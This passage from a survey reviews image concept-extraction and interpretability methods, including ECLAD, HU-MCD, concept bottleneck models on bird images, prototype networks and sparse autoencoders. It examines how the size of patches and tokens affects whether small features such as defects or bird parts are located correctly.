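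The team's ablation supports this. A single deep layer gave high-level concepts but missed intermediate ones, while a single shallow layer gave little more than edges. Using more than three layers reduced the halos that form around a feature as its influence spreads through the network. Cruder interpolation changed the concepts' borders but not the concepts themselves.

Early layers have limited influence on the clustering, however. The first group supplies only 64 of the 960 numbers in each descriptor, and k-means gives every number the same weight. If all the numbers varied equally, this group would account for a fifteenth of the squared distance between two pixels. Its actual share depends on the size of each layer's activations. Early layers also respond to dark dots in general, including dust, while the later layers that can distinguish a defect from dust no longer preserve the defect's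 exact location.

Pinhole pixels are also rare. A pinhole 3 pixels wide covers 9 of an image's 50,176 pixels, or 0.018%, whereas pinholes were 0.7% of the patches in the earlier example for ACE. The pinhole's descriptors are more distinctive than those of a patch that is mostly metal, which helps, but giving so few points their own centre still reduces the k-means error only slightly.

The team's tests with known answers don't settle whether it does. The tests used six artificial image datasets, and in most of them the network has to tell letters apart. In one, the classes differ only in the size of a letter B, which is 100 pixels high in one class and 40 in the other. Even the smaller B is taller than a cell of the coarsest grid.

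### A cheaper score for factory images

ECLAD needs a separate gradient for every class, which becomes slow with many images. *Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0*, the 2023 industrial version, first combines all the class scores *y* into one number:

g(y) = ‖y1ᵀ − 1yᵀ‖

The matrix inside the bars contains the difference between every pair of class scores. With two classes, g is proportional to the gap between their scores. One gradient of g shows how strongly each pixel affects the separation of the classes. The method adds the absolute gradients over a concept's pixels, averages the totals over the images that contain the concept, and divides each average by the highest one.

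The new score needs only one evaluation per image, but the two papers differ on how many the original needs. According to the 2023 paper, the original score takes one evaluation per concept and class, which would be 120 per image for 20 concepts and six classes. The ECLAD paper's analysis of computation counts one per class, which would be six. Clustering the pixels takes as much computation as before.

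The team applied the method to DenseNet-121 networks for three inspection tasks.

| Product | Images | Size at the network's input | Concepts | Highest-scoring concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass-fibre textiles | 1,800, each 4,288 by 2,848 pixels | 512 by 512 | 20 | punctures, broken threads, missing bindings, bindings 11 mm apart, bindings 22 mm apart |
| Carbon-fibre textiles | crops of 341 by 384 pixels from 500 photographs | 224 by 224 | 10 | folds in two directions, gaps (0.14) |
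| Solar modules | 5,000, each 512 by 512 pixels | 224 by 224 | 10 | missing panels, broken panels, foreign objects (0.28) |

Both textile networks classified every test image correctly, and the experts recognised the concepts as the signs they themselves look for. The remaining concepts scored below 0.01 for glass fibre and below 0.04 for solar modules. For carbon fibre, the paper gives both 0.3 and 0.03 as the upper limit, and only 0.03 would clearly separate the gaps from the unimportant concepts. The gap concept also appeared in some images labelled as normal. These images did contain gaps, so the experts could review their labels.

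The score that needs less computation puts small features at a disadvantage because it adds up gradients over a concept's area, whereas the original score averaged them. If two concepts have equally strong gradients at every pixel and one covers 100 times the area, its score is 100 times as high. The 0.14 for gaps may therefore partly reflect how narrow they are. Punctures still reached the top five on glass fibre, so a small feature can score well if its gradients are strong enough. The study neither compared the results with another method nor removed a defect to see whether the network's output changed.

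### Object masks in place of patches

HU-MCD, the method in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025), takes its patches from the Segment Anything Model, which learned from outlines drawn by people and can segment kinds of images it has not seen before. HU-MCD uses the model's finest segmentation, keeps every mask that covers at least 1% of the image, and passes each masked region through the classifier.

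HU-MCD sends the mask through the network with the image, much as ConEx does, instead of filling the rest of the picture with grey. The original form of this technique, layer masking, pads the edge of the mask with averages of the neighbouring visible pixels.

Segment Anything draws its masks so tightly that this padding could erase an object's shape. A car tyre, for example, might blend into a uniform area. HU-MCD therefore runs the first layer on the whole image and applies the mask afterwards. In a ResNet-50, the first filters are 7 pixels wide, so a filter centred on the edge of the mask covers 3 pixels beyond it. This would suit a pinhole, which is recognisable mainly by its contrast with the surrounding metal. If a mask covers more than a quarter of the image, HU-MCD shrinks it by the width of the filter so that a background mask does not reveal the object's outline.

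HU-MCD then clusters the activations of the masked regions. It represents each concept by several directions in the space of activations, where CRAFT uses one. Any activations *h* at the last layer before the class scores can then be split into a part hᵢ for each concept and a remainder h₀ that no concept covers. With the class's weights *w*, the score is, apart from a constant,

w · h = Σᵢ w · hᵢ + w · h₀

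The parts add up exactly to the network's score. If the method misses a feature that the network relies on, some of the score may show up in the remainder, where the user could notice it. But if a missed pinhole's activations resemble those of "metal", its contribution would be added to the metal concept instead, and the user could overlook the omission.

The team tested HU-MCD on a ResNet-50 and ten everyday ImageNet classes, including airliners, zebras and police vans. They compared it with ACE and with MCD, an earlier method that uses the cells of the feature map as its units. In an online study, 41 people saw an image with one region highlighted and picked the matching concept from five candidates, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

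| Method | Correct matches | Concepts that people found recognisable | Recognisable and described differently from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70.2% | 67.1% | 61.0% |
| ACE | 42.9% | 45.7% | 37.8% |
| MCD | 31.2% | 50.3% | 38.4% |

MCD had a low rate of correct matches because many of its concepts for the same class looked alike. People could often recognise the concepts one at a time but could not tell them apart. The study excluded participants who scored below 20%, which raises all the percentages somewhat, but the differences between HU-MCD and the other two methods are too large for the exclusion to explain.

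The team also ran deletion and insertion tests on 500 images, hiding or revealing each concept's regions in the image itself. HU-MCD did better than both MCD and ACE on deletion. On insertion, it was at least as good as MCD, while ACE did little better than chance. To keep the averages meaningful, the test included only concepts present in at least 75% of the images. A defect that occurs in one image out of ten would therefore have been excluded, even if HU-MCD had found it and ranked it correctly.

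### Would a segmentation model outline a pore?

The 1% rule excludes most of the features discussed so far, even if the segmentation model can detect them. In the 896-pixel-wide photograph from the first example, assuming it is square, a square mask covering 1% of the image is about 90 pixels wide, while the dark spot is 12. On a chest X-ray 40 cm wide, 1% is a square 4 cm wide, so the rule would exclude every lung nodule. Lowering the threshold means processing many more masks, some of which will be specks of no interest.

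Segment Anything also has to propose the mask in the first place. In its default automatic mode, it looks for an object at each point of a 32 by 32 grid. On the 896-pixel photograph the points are 28 pixels apart, so a 12-pixel spot would contain one less than a fifth of the time. A denser grid or enlarged crops would help, at a higher cost. Even then, a model trained on outlines of ordinary objects may treat a pore as part of the metal's surface. I'd expect

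 a pore with a sharp, closed edge to fare better than a hairline crack or a blurred lesion, but the ten everyday classes in the HU-MCD study cannot confirm this. A direct test would take images with outlined defects and count how many of the defects get a mask of their own.

The same question applies to *DCBM* (2024), a concept bottleneck model that crops the regions proposed by segmentation or detection models and clusters them into concepts. In both methods, a feature that the segmentation model misses cannot become a concept, even if the classifier relies on it heavily.

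Bianchi, Campi and colleagues avoid this dependence in *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification* by using the classifier's activations to choose where to crop. Their method groups similar feature maps of an image into three to eight average maps and crops one rectangle around the most active area of each. Like SPACE, it preserves scale by processing the crops without resizing them. But the maps come from the last convolutional layer, whose coarse grid limits how closely a crop can fit a small feature. Bianchi and colleagues also assume that concepts which are very rare among 500 images of a class are unlikely to matter. This is reasonable for a class such as cheeseburgers, but risky for defects, which can be important even when they are rare.

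### First on one measure and last on another

Pixel descriptors and object masks are both meant to improve localisation, and testing whether they do requires data in which the right answer is known. Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe (2026), two of whom also developed ECLAD, made such a comparison in *CENDRe* for networks that classify time series, such as vibration signals from machines. Their artificial signals have 400 time steps, and the classes differ in whether the signal contains a square, triangle or circle 40 steps long.

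CENDRe groups descriptors much as ECLAD does but locates the concepts differently. The CENDRe paper argues that an enlarged map places a response at the centre of a cell, although anything in the cell's receptive field may have caused it. CENDRe instead measures how much closer a descriptor is to its own concept's centre than to the centres of other concepts. It then uses gradients to find which points of the original signal increase that difference.

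Both of the study's measures start from alignment, the share of a concept's mask that lies inside the true region of a pattern. Soft representation correctness takes the best-aligned concept for each true pattern and averages these alignments. It ignores how important the method considers the concept. Soft importance correctness goes through the concepts instead:

sIC = Σₖ (best alignment of concept *k* with any pattern × importance of *k*) / Σₖ (importance of *k*)

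So a method can find every pattern and still score badly on importance if it gives most of the weight to other, poorly aligned concepts. The table gives averages over nine sets of signals, three types of network and eleven training runs of each. ECLAD-ts is the time-series version of ECLAD, and MultiVISION groups stretches of the signal that strongly activate the network. The three versions of CENDRe differ in how they cluster.

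| Method | Representation | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| ECLAD-ts | 0.741 | 0.556 |
| CENDRe, k-means | 0.704 | 0.658 |
| CENDRe, silhouette | 0.651 | 0.792 |
| CENDRe, HDBSCAN | 0.633 | 0.858 |
| MultiVISION | 0.525 | 0.722 |

ECLAD-ts ranked first on representation and last on importance, and the four methods other than MultiVISION rank in reverse order on the two measures. In the original ECLAD study, however, ECLAD did better than ACE on importance, measured as the average importance of relevant concepts minus that of irrelevant ones. The two studies used different measures, data and comparison methods, so their results do not contradict each other, but neither supports a general claim that ECLAD scores importance well or badly.

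Part of the reversal may come from how Holzapfel and colleagues ran the comparison. ECLAD-ts, MultiVISION and the k-means version of CENDRe need a fixed number of concepts, and they reported the number that gave the best representation score. This favours those methods on representation and may lower their importance scores. ECLAD-ts also marks a whole square, although the network may rely mostly on the square's corners, which CENDRe emphasises. ECLAD-ts's lead over the k-means version in representation was statistically clear for only one of the three types of network, while its deficit in importance was clear for all three.

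The importance measure is also flawed, because it can give a high score to masks that don't locate anything. The team counts the absence of a shape as a pattern too, since a network can learn to detect it. A shape fills only a tenth of the signal, so a mask spread evenly over all 400 steps would have an alignment of at least 0.9 with "no square here". A method that returned only such masks would therefore score at least 0.9 on importance. This may be why MultiVISION, whose concepts showed no coherent pattern in the team's examples, beat ECLAD-ts on this measure. The problem grows as features shrink. If the shape filled 1% of the signal, the same mask would score at least 0.99.

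## Bird parts and patches that are too small

The Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB) dataset can be used to test localisation on real images, because annotators marked the positions of parts such as the beak, crown and legs in each of its 11,788 photographs. They also recorded attributes such as "grey leg". The dataset covers 200 species, many of which differ only in a few details of this kind.

The units in the X-ray and factory cases were mostly too large, but with birds they can be too large or too small. A model that scores "grey leg" from the whole image can infer the answer from the rest of the bird. A patch that is too small may show only brown feathers, which could belong to the wing, the back or the tail.

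### How a concept bottleneck model scores a part

Unlike G-CBM, which finds its own concepts, the original concept bottleneck models learn from images in which people have labelled the concepts. In *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) examined the post-hoc model, which takes fewer resources to build and adds concepts to an already trained network in three steps.

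1. For each concept, take about 100 images that show it and about 100 that do not. Average the network's last feature maps over the grid, then find a direction cⱼ for concept *j* as in TCAV.
2. For a new image *x*, average the feature maps in the same way to get f(x). The concept's score is uⱼ = cⱼ · f(x).
3. Score each species *k* by the weighted sum Σⱼ θⱼₖ uⱼ plus a constant, where the weights θⱼₖ come from training.

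The product θⱼₖuⱼ is the concept's contribution to the species, and the explanation lists the concepts with the largest contributions.

Averaging discards position, but applying cⱼ to each grid cell separately recovers it. Aysel and colleagues did this and enlarged the resulting map to the size of the image. As with Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121, the map divides the score among the cells.

### Scores for a part that come from the whole bird

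In a photograph of a white-breasted nuthatch, the map for "grey leg" covered the bird's entire body. In another photograph, the map for "blue crown" highlighted the area around the leg.

To measure such errors, Aysel and colleagues matched 89 of the 112 concepts in common use to one of 12 body parts. Let pⱼ be the marked centre of the part that concept *j* names, and let Ωⱼ be the region with the highest values in the concept's map. For the *l* most important concepts in an image, the concept location metric is

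CLM = (1/l) · Σⱼ [pⱼ lies in Ωⱼ]

where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The size of Ωⱼ is a choice. The team began with a twelfth of the image, roughly the area of one body part, and then allowed larger regions. The last column below gives the score one would expect from pixels picked at random.

| Size of the region | Most important concept | Five most important | Random pixels |
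|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12 of the image | 13.3% | 12.9% | 8.3% |
| 1/4 of the image | 33.4% | 31.8% | 25.0% |
| 1/2 of the image | 59.0% | 53.9% | 50.0% |

The maps did only slightly better than chance. Even this advantage may not come from finding the right part, since a map that covers the bird but not the sky would also beat random pixels.

Some concepts had no correct location because they were absent from the image. The most important concept was present in only 49.3% of the test images. For an American redstart, which has a black throat, that concept was "white throat". The location metric still counts such concepts, so it partly measures whether the model chose the right concept.

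A map also can't prove that a model depends on the area it highlights. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) tested this dependence by blacking out parts of the bird. If a model judges tail colour from the tail, hiding the tail should change that score much more than hiding another part. On CUB, the scores of an ordinary concept bottleneck model changed by 0.113 on average when the team hid the relevant part and by 0.107 when they hid an unrelated one. The scores of three newer kinds of model changed less with either part hidden, and the gap between the two changes was equally small. In one example, a model's prediction of tail colour stayed the same with the tail hidden.

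The colour of a bird's head often indicates the colour of its tail, so Raman and colleagues also tested artificial images in which each shape varied independently. They could still shift the concept scores of seven-layer networks by more than 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, by altering only pixels outside the concept's area. Correlated parts cannot explain this result, although these were worst-case alterations that ordinary photographs would rarely contain.

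### Labels that reward recognising the species

The usual training labels for CUB make the problem worse. Researchers generally use a version in which a majority vote sets the concepts for each species, so every photograph of a species has the same labels. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that a model could reach 100% concept accuracy by recognising the species and looking up its attributes. For a species labelled as having grey legs, it would report grey legs even in a photograph where the legs were under water.

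These labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time. Parts may be hidden, the sexes of a species may differ, and the single annotator of each photograph sometimes made mistakes. When Saralajew and colleagues gave a classifier only the individual annotations, it identified the species correctly 37.5% of the time, while widely used concept bottleneck models exceed 70%. Noise in the annotations accounts for some of the gap, but the models may also be using information that the named concepts don't capture.

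To find out where that information enters, the team replaced the usual ResNet-50 with BagNet, a network in which each feature depends on one small patch, and tried patches 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide. With local patches, a separate classifier's accuracy at predicting the species from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%, close to the accuracy achievable from the annotations alone. Much of the extra information had therefore come from features that covered large parts of the image.

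Even with smaller patches, the model did not always use the right part. With the species-level labels, the local scores for body, wing and tail concepts often relied on the head. A head patch that identifies the species also predicts every label attached to that species. A small patch limits how much of the bird can affect a score, but the labels still influence which patch the model relies on.

### When the patch is too small for CLIP

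Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) developed the *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* to try to tie each concept to its part during training. It needs no human concept labels. The language model GPT-4o writes the list of concepts, and CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, helps locate them.

The main network, a ResNet-50, turns the image into a 7 by 7 grid, averages the grid and scores the concepts. During training, the method cuts one patch from the image for each of the 49 cells. CLIP compares every patch with every concept, and the method keeps the best matches for each patch (seven in the final version for CUB). Each concept has a prototype, a learned list of numbers that represents its typical appearance. An additional classification task trains the prototypes on the cells whose patches CLIP matched to them. A penalty pushes the main network to base each concept's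 score on the cells that most resemble its prototype.

Patch size affects only what CLIP receives. There are always 49 patches, and those wider than 32 pixels overlap. This makes the comparison cleaner than the one for G-CBM, where larger patches also meant fewer patches. Jeon and colleagues tested widths of 32 and 56 pixels on CUB, each with four combinations of two other settings. The table gives the average over the four combinations and the results for the combination they chose.

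| Measure | 32 pixels, average | 56 pixels, average | 32 pixels, chosen settings | 56 pixels, chosen settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 74.3% | 75.2% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| Top concepts that GPT-4o judged present | 77.5% | 76.9% | 77.3% | 76.6% |
| Highlighted area contains the part's marked point | 71.4% | 71.1% | 71.7% | 72.4% |
| IoU with the box around the part | 27.9% | 29.4% | 28.0% | 29.7% |
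| Share of the box that the highlighted area covers | 43.6% | 50.1% | 44.1% | 51.2% |

When the patches shrank to 32 pixels, accuracy barely changed, but coverage of the part fell by about 7 percentage points. Jeon and colleagues explain that a 56-pixel patch usually shows enough of a bird for CLIP to match it to the right part, while a 32-pixel patch often does not. The smaller patch has only a third of the area. It probably also has to be enlarged more to fit the usual version of CLIP, which takes inputs 224 pixels wide, so blur may contribute.

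The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that the smaller patches produced smaller highlighted areas without moving them to the wrong part. If one treats the averages as a single typical case, the IoU and coverage together imply that the highlighted area was about as large as the part's box with 32-pixel patches and about 1.2 times as large with 56-pixel patches. The share of the highlighted area inside the box was nearly the same, at 44% and 42%. This explanation would also account for the areas containing the marked point equally often. Measuring how well CLIP names parts at each patch size would separate the two explanations, but the study does not report such a test.

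The method improved localisation. With the chosen settings, the highlighted area contained the marked point in 72.4% of cases, compared with 65.3% and 53.8% for two earlier models that also need no concept labels. When Jeon and colleagues blanked out the part, the concept kept 79% of its score on average, compared with 87% and 90% for the other models. The reported drop of 0.177 implies that a typical score fell from about 0.85 to 0.68, so the model would usually still classify the removed part as present.

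### Prototype networks with fixed patches

Prototype networks explain an answer by comparing regions of the image with learned examples. A user might see that a bird's wing resembles a patch of wing from a training photograph. In the notation of *Beyond L₂* (2026), the network turns an image into a grid of patches zₗ, each a list of numbers, and compares them with every prototype pⱼ:

aⱼ = maxₗ sim(zₗ, pⱼ)

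The class score is a weighted sum of these activations. Taking the maximum avoids the dilution from averaging, because one strongly matching cell is enough to produce a high activation, however many other cells there are. But in the standard designs, ProtoPNet and PIP-Net, each prototype corresponds to a small patch of fixed size.

Alehdaghi, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Patches* that such patches often contain too little context to represent a meaningful part. The network may then learn several prototypes for nearly the same pattern, or ones that show only texture. Boneh Shitrit, Kedem and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection in *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification*. A fixed block of patches has the shape the network's designer chose, while a pair of horns is curved and may appear in two separate places.

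Other studies have found prototypes with these faults, though not all attribute them to patch size. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) shows a PIP-Net prototype that mixes throats and heads of different colours. According to *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025), ProtoPNet mostly learned low-level image features instead of parts. PIP-Net uses fixed patches too, but it had the best prototypes in that evaluation, so the training method must also matter.

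### Regions that adjust to the part

PCMNet, the network in *Beyond Patches*, learns its regions. For every cell of the feature map, it estimates how strongly the cell belongs to each of several parts or to the background, with the shares adding up to 1. It then combines the features of each part, whatever the part's size or shape. During training, a penalty keeps examples of the same part similar and the centres of different parts far apart. PCMNet then groups each part's features within each class, so a part such as "head" can yield several more specific concepts.

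Alehdaghi and colleagues compared it with earlier networks on CUB. To test how much the explanations mattered, they removed the most important concepts and measured how the network's prediction changed.

| Network | Species accuracy | Drop after removing one concept | Drop after removing five |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 81.5% | 9.4 | 75.5 |
| PIP-Net | 82.0% | 9.4 | 89.8 |
| ProtoViT | 85.3% | 14.2 | 59.0 |
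| PCMNet | 85.1% | 54.3 | 89.8 |

PCMNet's large drop when one concept is removed shows that its explanations concentrate the evidence, but not that the concepts are easier to recognise. As with large crops in FACE, a concept may score well simply because it covers more of the bird. After five concepts were removed, PCMNet and PIP-Net were level.

The ablation also suggests that adjustable regions were not the main cause of the improvement. In the starting network, which learned its own regions but had no concept grouping, removing the three most important concepts caused a drop of only 4.9. Adding the grouping step alone raised the drop to 55.3. The complete PCMNet reached 64.9, compared with 58.6 for PIP-Net. The study did not use CUB's marked positions to check whether the learned regions matched real parts.

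Boneh Shitrit and colleagues test region size more directly, on gazelles instead of birds. Their network has to tell males from females in photographs from automatic cameras, mainly by the horns, neck and build. It uses the 16-pixel tokens of DINOv3, a vision transformer that stays unchanged during training. Each prototype is a set of 4 to 12 members, and each member can match a token anywhere in the image.

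Members of the same set compete for tokens, which makes two of them less likely to match the same, clearer horn. A member with no good match can drop out, for example when a gazelle in profile shows only one horn. The prototype's activation is still the average over all members, so missing parts lower it.

On 240 test images, the sets reached 87.9% accuracy, compared with 84.1% for single-member prototypes on the same tokens and 89.1% for a linear classifier without prototypes. The gain over single-member prototypes is about nine images, and the sets had at least four times as many learned vectors, so region size may not explain all of it. The network still learned several near-duplicate horn prototypes, which the team considers useful when the background hides part of an animal.

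Adjustable regions can also become too large. *ProtoMask* (2025) describes a prototype network that takes its regions from a segmentation model. The masks included no consistent small parts, and many prototypes represented most of the object. The network also learned many duplicate prototypes, so duplicates can occur with large regions as well as with small patches.

### Linking each patch to the whole image

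A patch can stay small if the model gets the missing context from elsewhere. The model in *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* does this with two levels. At the upper level, CLIP compares the whole image with a list of general concepts, which on CUB are the species names. At the lower level, it compares each patch with 312 attributes, such as the colour or shape of a part. The model estimates which concepts are relevant at each level and switches off the others. The lower level's answer uses each species' highest score from any patch.

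A table of which attributes belong to which species links the levels. If the upper level selects two similar species of gull, the lower level considers only the attributes that the table lists for those gulls. A patch of white feathers then has far fewer possible descriptions.

On CUB, the link raised the accuracy of the patch level from 59.6% to 73.2%, while the accuracy of the whole-image level hardly changed, from 78.9% to 79.5%. The selected attributes also matched the annotations for each photograph more closely. The Jaccard index, which divides the number of attributes that were both selected and annotated by the number that were selected, annotated or both, rose from 10.4% to 17.6%.

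Some of this improvement may not come from better recognition of parts. Because the upper level supplies likely species, the lower level can return attributes typical of those species even if the photograph doesn't show them. The model's design thus builds in the shortcut that Saralajew and colleagues warn about. The Jaccard index cannot detect this shortcut because the index ignores where in the image the model found an attribute.

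The study also varied the number of patches. The widths below assume an image 224 pixels wide.

| Patches | Patch width | Patch-level accuracy | Jaccard index, photograph | Jaccard index, species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 112 pixels | 73.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% |
| 9 | 75 pixels | 72.0% | 16.1% | 27.2% |
| 16 | 56 pixels | 73.2% | 17.6% | 32.5% |
| 64 | 28 pixels | 73.4% | 18.0% | 31.5% |
| 256 | 14 pixels | 73.4% | 16.7% | 27.4% |

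Accuracy is again a poor guide to the best patch size, while agreement with the annotations is highest at the two middle sizes. The differences for individual photographs are small and have no error margins, but the same pattern is clearer in the species figures. A patch has to be small enough to isolate a part and large enough for the encoder to recognise it, and no single width meets both conditions for every model. Here, 28-pixel patches worked about as well as 56-pixel ones, perhaps because the upper level had already narrowed down the species. In the model of Jeon and colleagues, however, reducing the width from 56 to 32 pixels lowered coverage of the part.

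## Token size and sparse autoencoders in vision transformers

In the bird models, a very small patch was recognisable only in the context of the rest of the image. A vision transformer supplies this context because its layers mix information among all the tokens, the fixed-size squares into which it divides the image. Sparse autoencoders are designed to find concepts in the activations of these tokens without labels. Their users can choose how much of the photograph each token covers, even though its width is fixed.

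### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild the activations of a larger one. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, ran images through an unchanged vision transformer and recorded the activations of individual tokens at one layer. For a token with activations *x*, the autoencoder computes

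f(x) = max(0, W₁(x − b₂) + b₁)

x̂ = W₂ f(x) + b₂

Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂. The list f(x) is much longer than *x*, and each entry is the strength of one feature in that token. The matching column of W₂ is the feature's direction, so the rebuilt activations x̂ are a weighted sum of directions, much as in CRAFT's matrix factorisation. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

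where the first term is the error and the second is a penalty on activity, which keeps most features at zero for any one token. To find out what a feature stands for, a user usually looks at the images and tokens where it is strongest.

A sparse autoencoder is more likely to capture rare patterns than CRAFT, which finds 25 concepts per class. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on 100 million tokens. But the sparsity penalty makes the autoencoder ignore patterns that are too weak. Suppose a dark dot adds a component of length *a* to a token's activations, in a direction of length 1 that no other feature shares. If the dot's feature has the value *z*, it adds (a − z)² + λz to the training loss, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2. If *a* is less than λ/2, the best value is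 zero, so the autoencoder leaves out the dot even though the network's activations contain it.

The TopK version replaces the penalty with a fixed limit, keeping only the *k* strongest features of each token. Beattie and colleagues tried limits between 16 and 128 on butterfly images. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, used a dictionary of 32,000 concepts for the transformer DINOv2 but allowed only eight per token. At that limit, a dot that shares its token with a wing edge, several colours and a vein would be recorded only if its feature were among the eight strongest.

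### Marking a small feature and encoding it

An autoencoder produces one value per feature for each token, so the smallest area it can mark is a whole token. The token's activations may still encode a smaller detail, such as a dark dot in one corner. A colour token 16 pixels wide contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 values, and the large DINOv3 network that Beattie and colleagues used represents each token with 1,024 numbers. The first step therefore has enough numbers to preserve every pixel, although later layers may discard some of the detail. If they preserve the dot, the autoencoder can learn a "dark dot" feature, but its map will highlight the whole token.

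For most of their experiments, Beattie and colleagues resized every image to produce 256 tokens. For a square photograph 2,048 pixels wide, these form a 16-by-16 grid, so each token covers a square 128 pixels wide in the original. A spot 20 pixels wide, treated as a square, fills about 2.4% of that area. Resizing also shrinks the photograph by a factor of eight, so the spot is only 2.5 pixels wide when it reaches the network. A token could still encode that something dark is there, but it could hardly encode whether it was a ring or a solid dot.

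Stevens and colleagues test what a feature does by changing its value, rebuilding the activations and adding back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reproduce. They compare the network's output before and after the change. Suppressing a feature for sand, for example, removed sand from a network's labelled map of a scene and left the other elements in place. This shows that a feature affects the output, but it doesn't show which property inside the highlighted square the feature represents.

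Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, make that property visible by turning the edited tokens back into a picture. They change a token's activations *h* to

h′ = h + (γ − 1) · z · w

where *z* is the feature's value in that token, *w* is its direction and γ is the factor by which they strengthen or weaken it. One feature was strongest on birds with pale tail feathers, which could have meant the colour, the tail's pose or the fact that the birds were flying. Strengthening it turned the tail bright white.

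To measure how much the edited pictures help, the team had a language model guess which of two similar images would activate a feature more strongly. For bird photographs and DINOv3, it was right 66.3% of the time after seeing only the images with the highest activations. Adding images with low activations raised this to 73.0%, and adding the edited pictures as well raised it to 74.8%. The edited pictures helped in seven of eight combinations of dataset and network, but never by more than 1.8 percentage points.

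The method is less precise for a feature confined to one token, because it always edits at least four tokens. The edits are also unreliable. When Gu and colleagues strengthened or weakened single token features, the features they measured afterwards changed in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time.

### Finding the traits that separate butterflies

Beattie and colleagues want to find visual traits that nobody has named yet. Since there is no list of unknown traits to check results against, they tested whether their method could rediscover known ones without being told what to look for.

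The researchers began with ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes in which people have outlined the objects. They trained each method on other images, then looked for the single feature that best predicted which tokens belonged to each class. Average precision measures how well a feature ranks the tokens of a class above all others, and a perfect score is 1. The researchers counted a class as recovered if its best feature had an average precision of at least 0.3. Among the 16 tokens that activate a feature most strongly, purity is the share with the same label.

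| Method | Mean average precision | Classes recovered | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.031 | 2.6% | 0.795 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.093 | 7.9% | 0.612 |
| Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation | 0.088 | 7.9% | 0.696 |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 0.224 | 26.4% | 0.748 |
| Nested TopK autoencoder | 0.389 | 57.6% | 0.788 |

The nested version is also trained to rebuild the activations from only the first few features in its list, which encourages those features to represent general patterns. It used 64 features per token, compared with 256 for the two factorisation methods, so its lead doesn't come from using more features at once. A larger dictionary may have helped, since the autoencoders had 16,384 features and principal component analysis had at most 1,024. But k-means recovered almost nothing, even with 16,384 clusters.

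The team next trained autoencoders on 56,300 fish images and tested them on 4,600 others, using outlines of ten body parts. The autoencoders recovered seven of the ten, with a mean average precision of 0.543. Parts that occupied more tokens generally scored better. This is the closest the study comes to testing the effect of feature size, but a part can occupy few tokens because it is small or because few of the fish show it. Beattie and colleagues suggest that rare structures may need more data, targeted sampling or new algorithms.

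The main test used 24,800 images of *Heliconius* butterflies. Two species, *H. erato* and *H. melpomene*, have evolved to look so alike that specialists tell them apart by small differences in pattern. The autoencoder learned its features without species labels. The labels came in only afterwards, when the team ranked the features by how well they separated the species. For each image, they took a feature's highest value in any token and calculated

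selectivity = 2 · |U / (n₁n₂) − 0.5|

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of images of each species. If one pairs every *H. erato* with every *H. melpomene*, U is the number of pairs in which a chosen species has the higher value. The fraction U/(n₁n₂) is therefore the same quantity as the AUROC in the X-ray studies. A selectivity of 1 means perfect separation, and 0 means chance. As in the prototype networks, taking the highest value suits a trait that fills only one token.

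The team compared three pairs of look-alike subspecies, and a butterfly specialist among them examined the five highest-ranked features for each pair. Twelve of the fifteen matched a known diagnostic trait, including the top feature for every pair. Another marked a white patch on the forewing for which no diagnostic trait is well documented, and the activity of the last two was too diffuse to interpret with confidence. The method also revealed an *H. erato* mislabelled as *H. melpomene* in the data.

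The twelve matches cover only three traits, one per pair: the fringe of the hindwing, black bars on the hindwing, and the position of a red patch on the forewing. The top five features came from several autoencoders with different settings, so a trait could appear more than once. The study counts how many top features match known traits, but not how many known traits are missing from the list. None of the three traits is an isolated dot. The fringe is narrow, but it runs along the wing's edge and so passes through many tokens.

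Each butterfly image had 384 tokens instead of 256. With 384 tokens, the 20-pixel spot in the earlier example would fill 3.7% of a token. Beattie and colleagues compared different layers, network sizes and types of autoencoder, but they did not vary the number of tokens while keeping everything else the same. Their results therefore can't show whether a finer grid would have revealed more traits.

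### What other work shows about token size

*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) compares transformers trained on ImageNet with tokens 16 and 28 pixels wide. With the larger tokens, the highest-scoring token fell inside the box around the main object more often (the score for this rose from 0.44 to 0.52), but classification accuracy dropped from 62% to 55%. A smaller share of the larger tokens showed only background, which had attracted high scores at the smaller size. The test concerns whole objects, so it doesn't support using larger tokens to find small details.

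Smaller tokens usually help recognition. *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (2026) describes experiments from 2025 in which shrinking tokens towards single pixels steadily improved classification, object detection and object outlining. Interpolating coarse tokens into a longer list helped little, as one would expect from ECLAD's enlarged feature maps.

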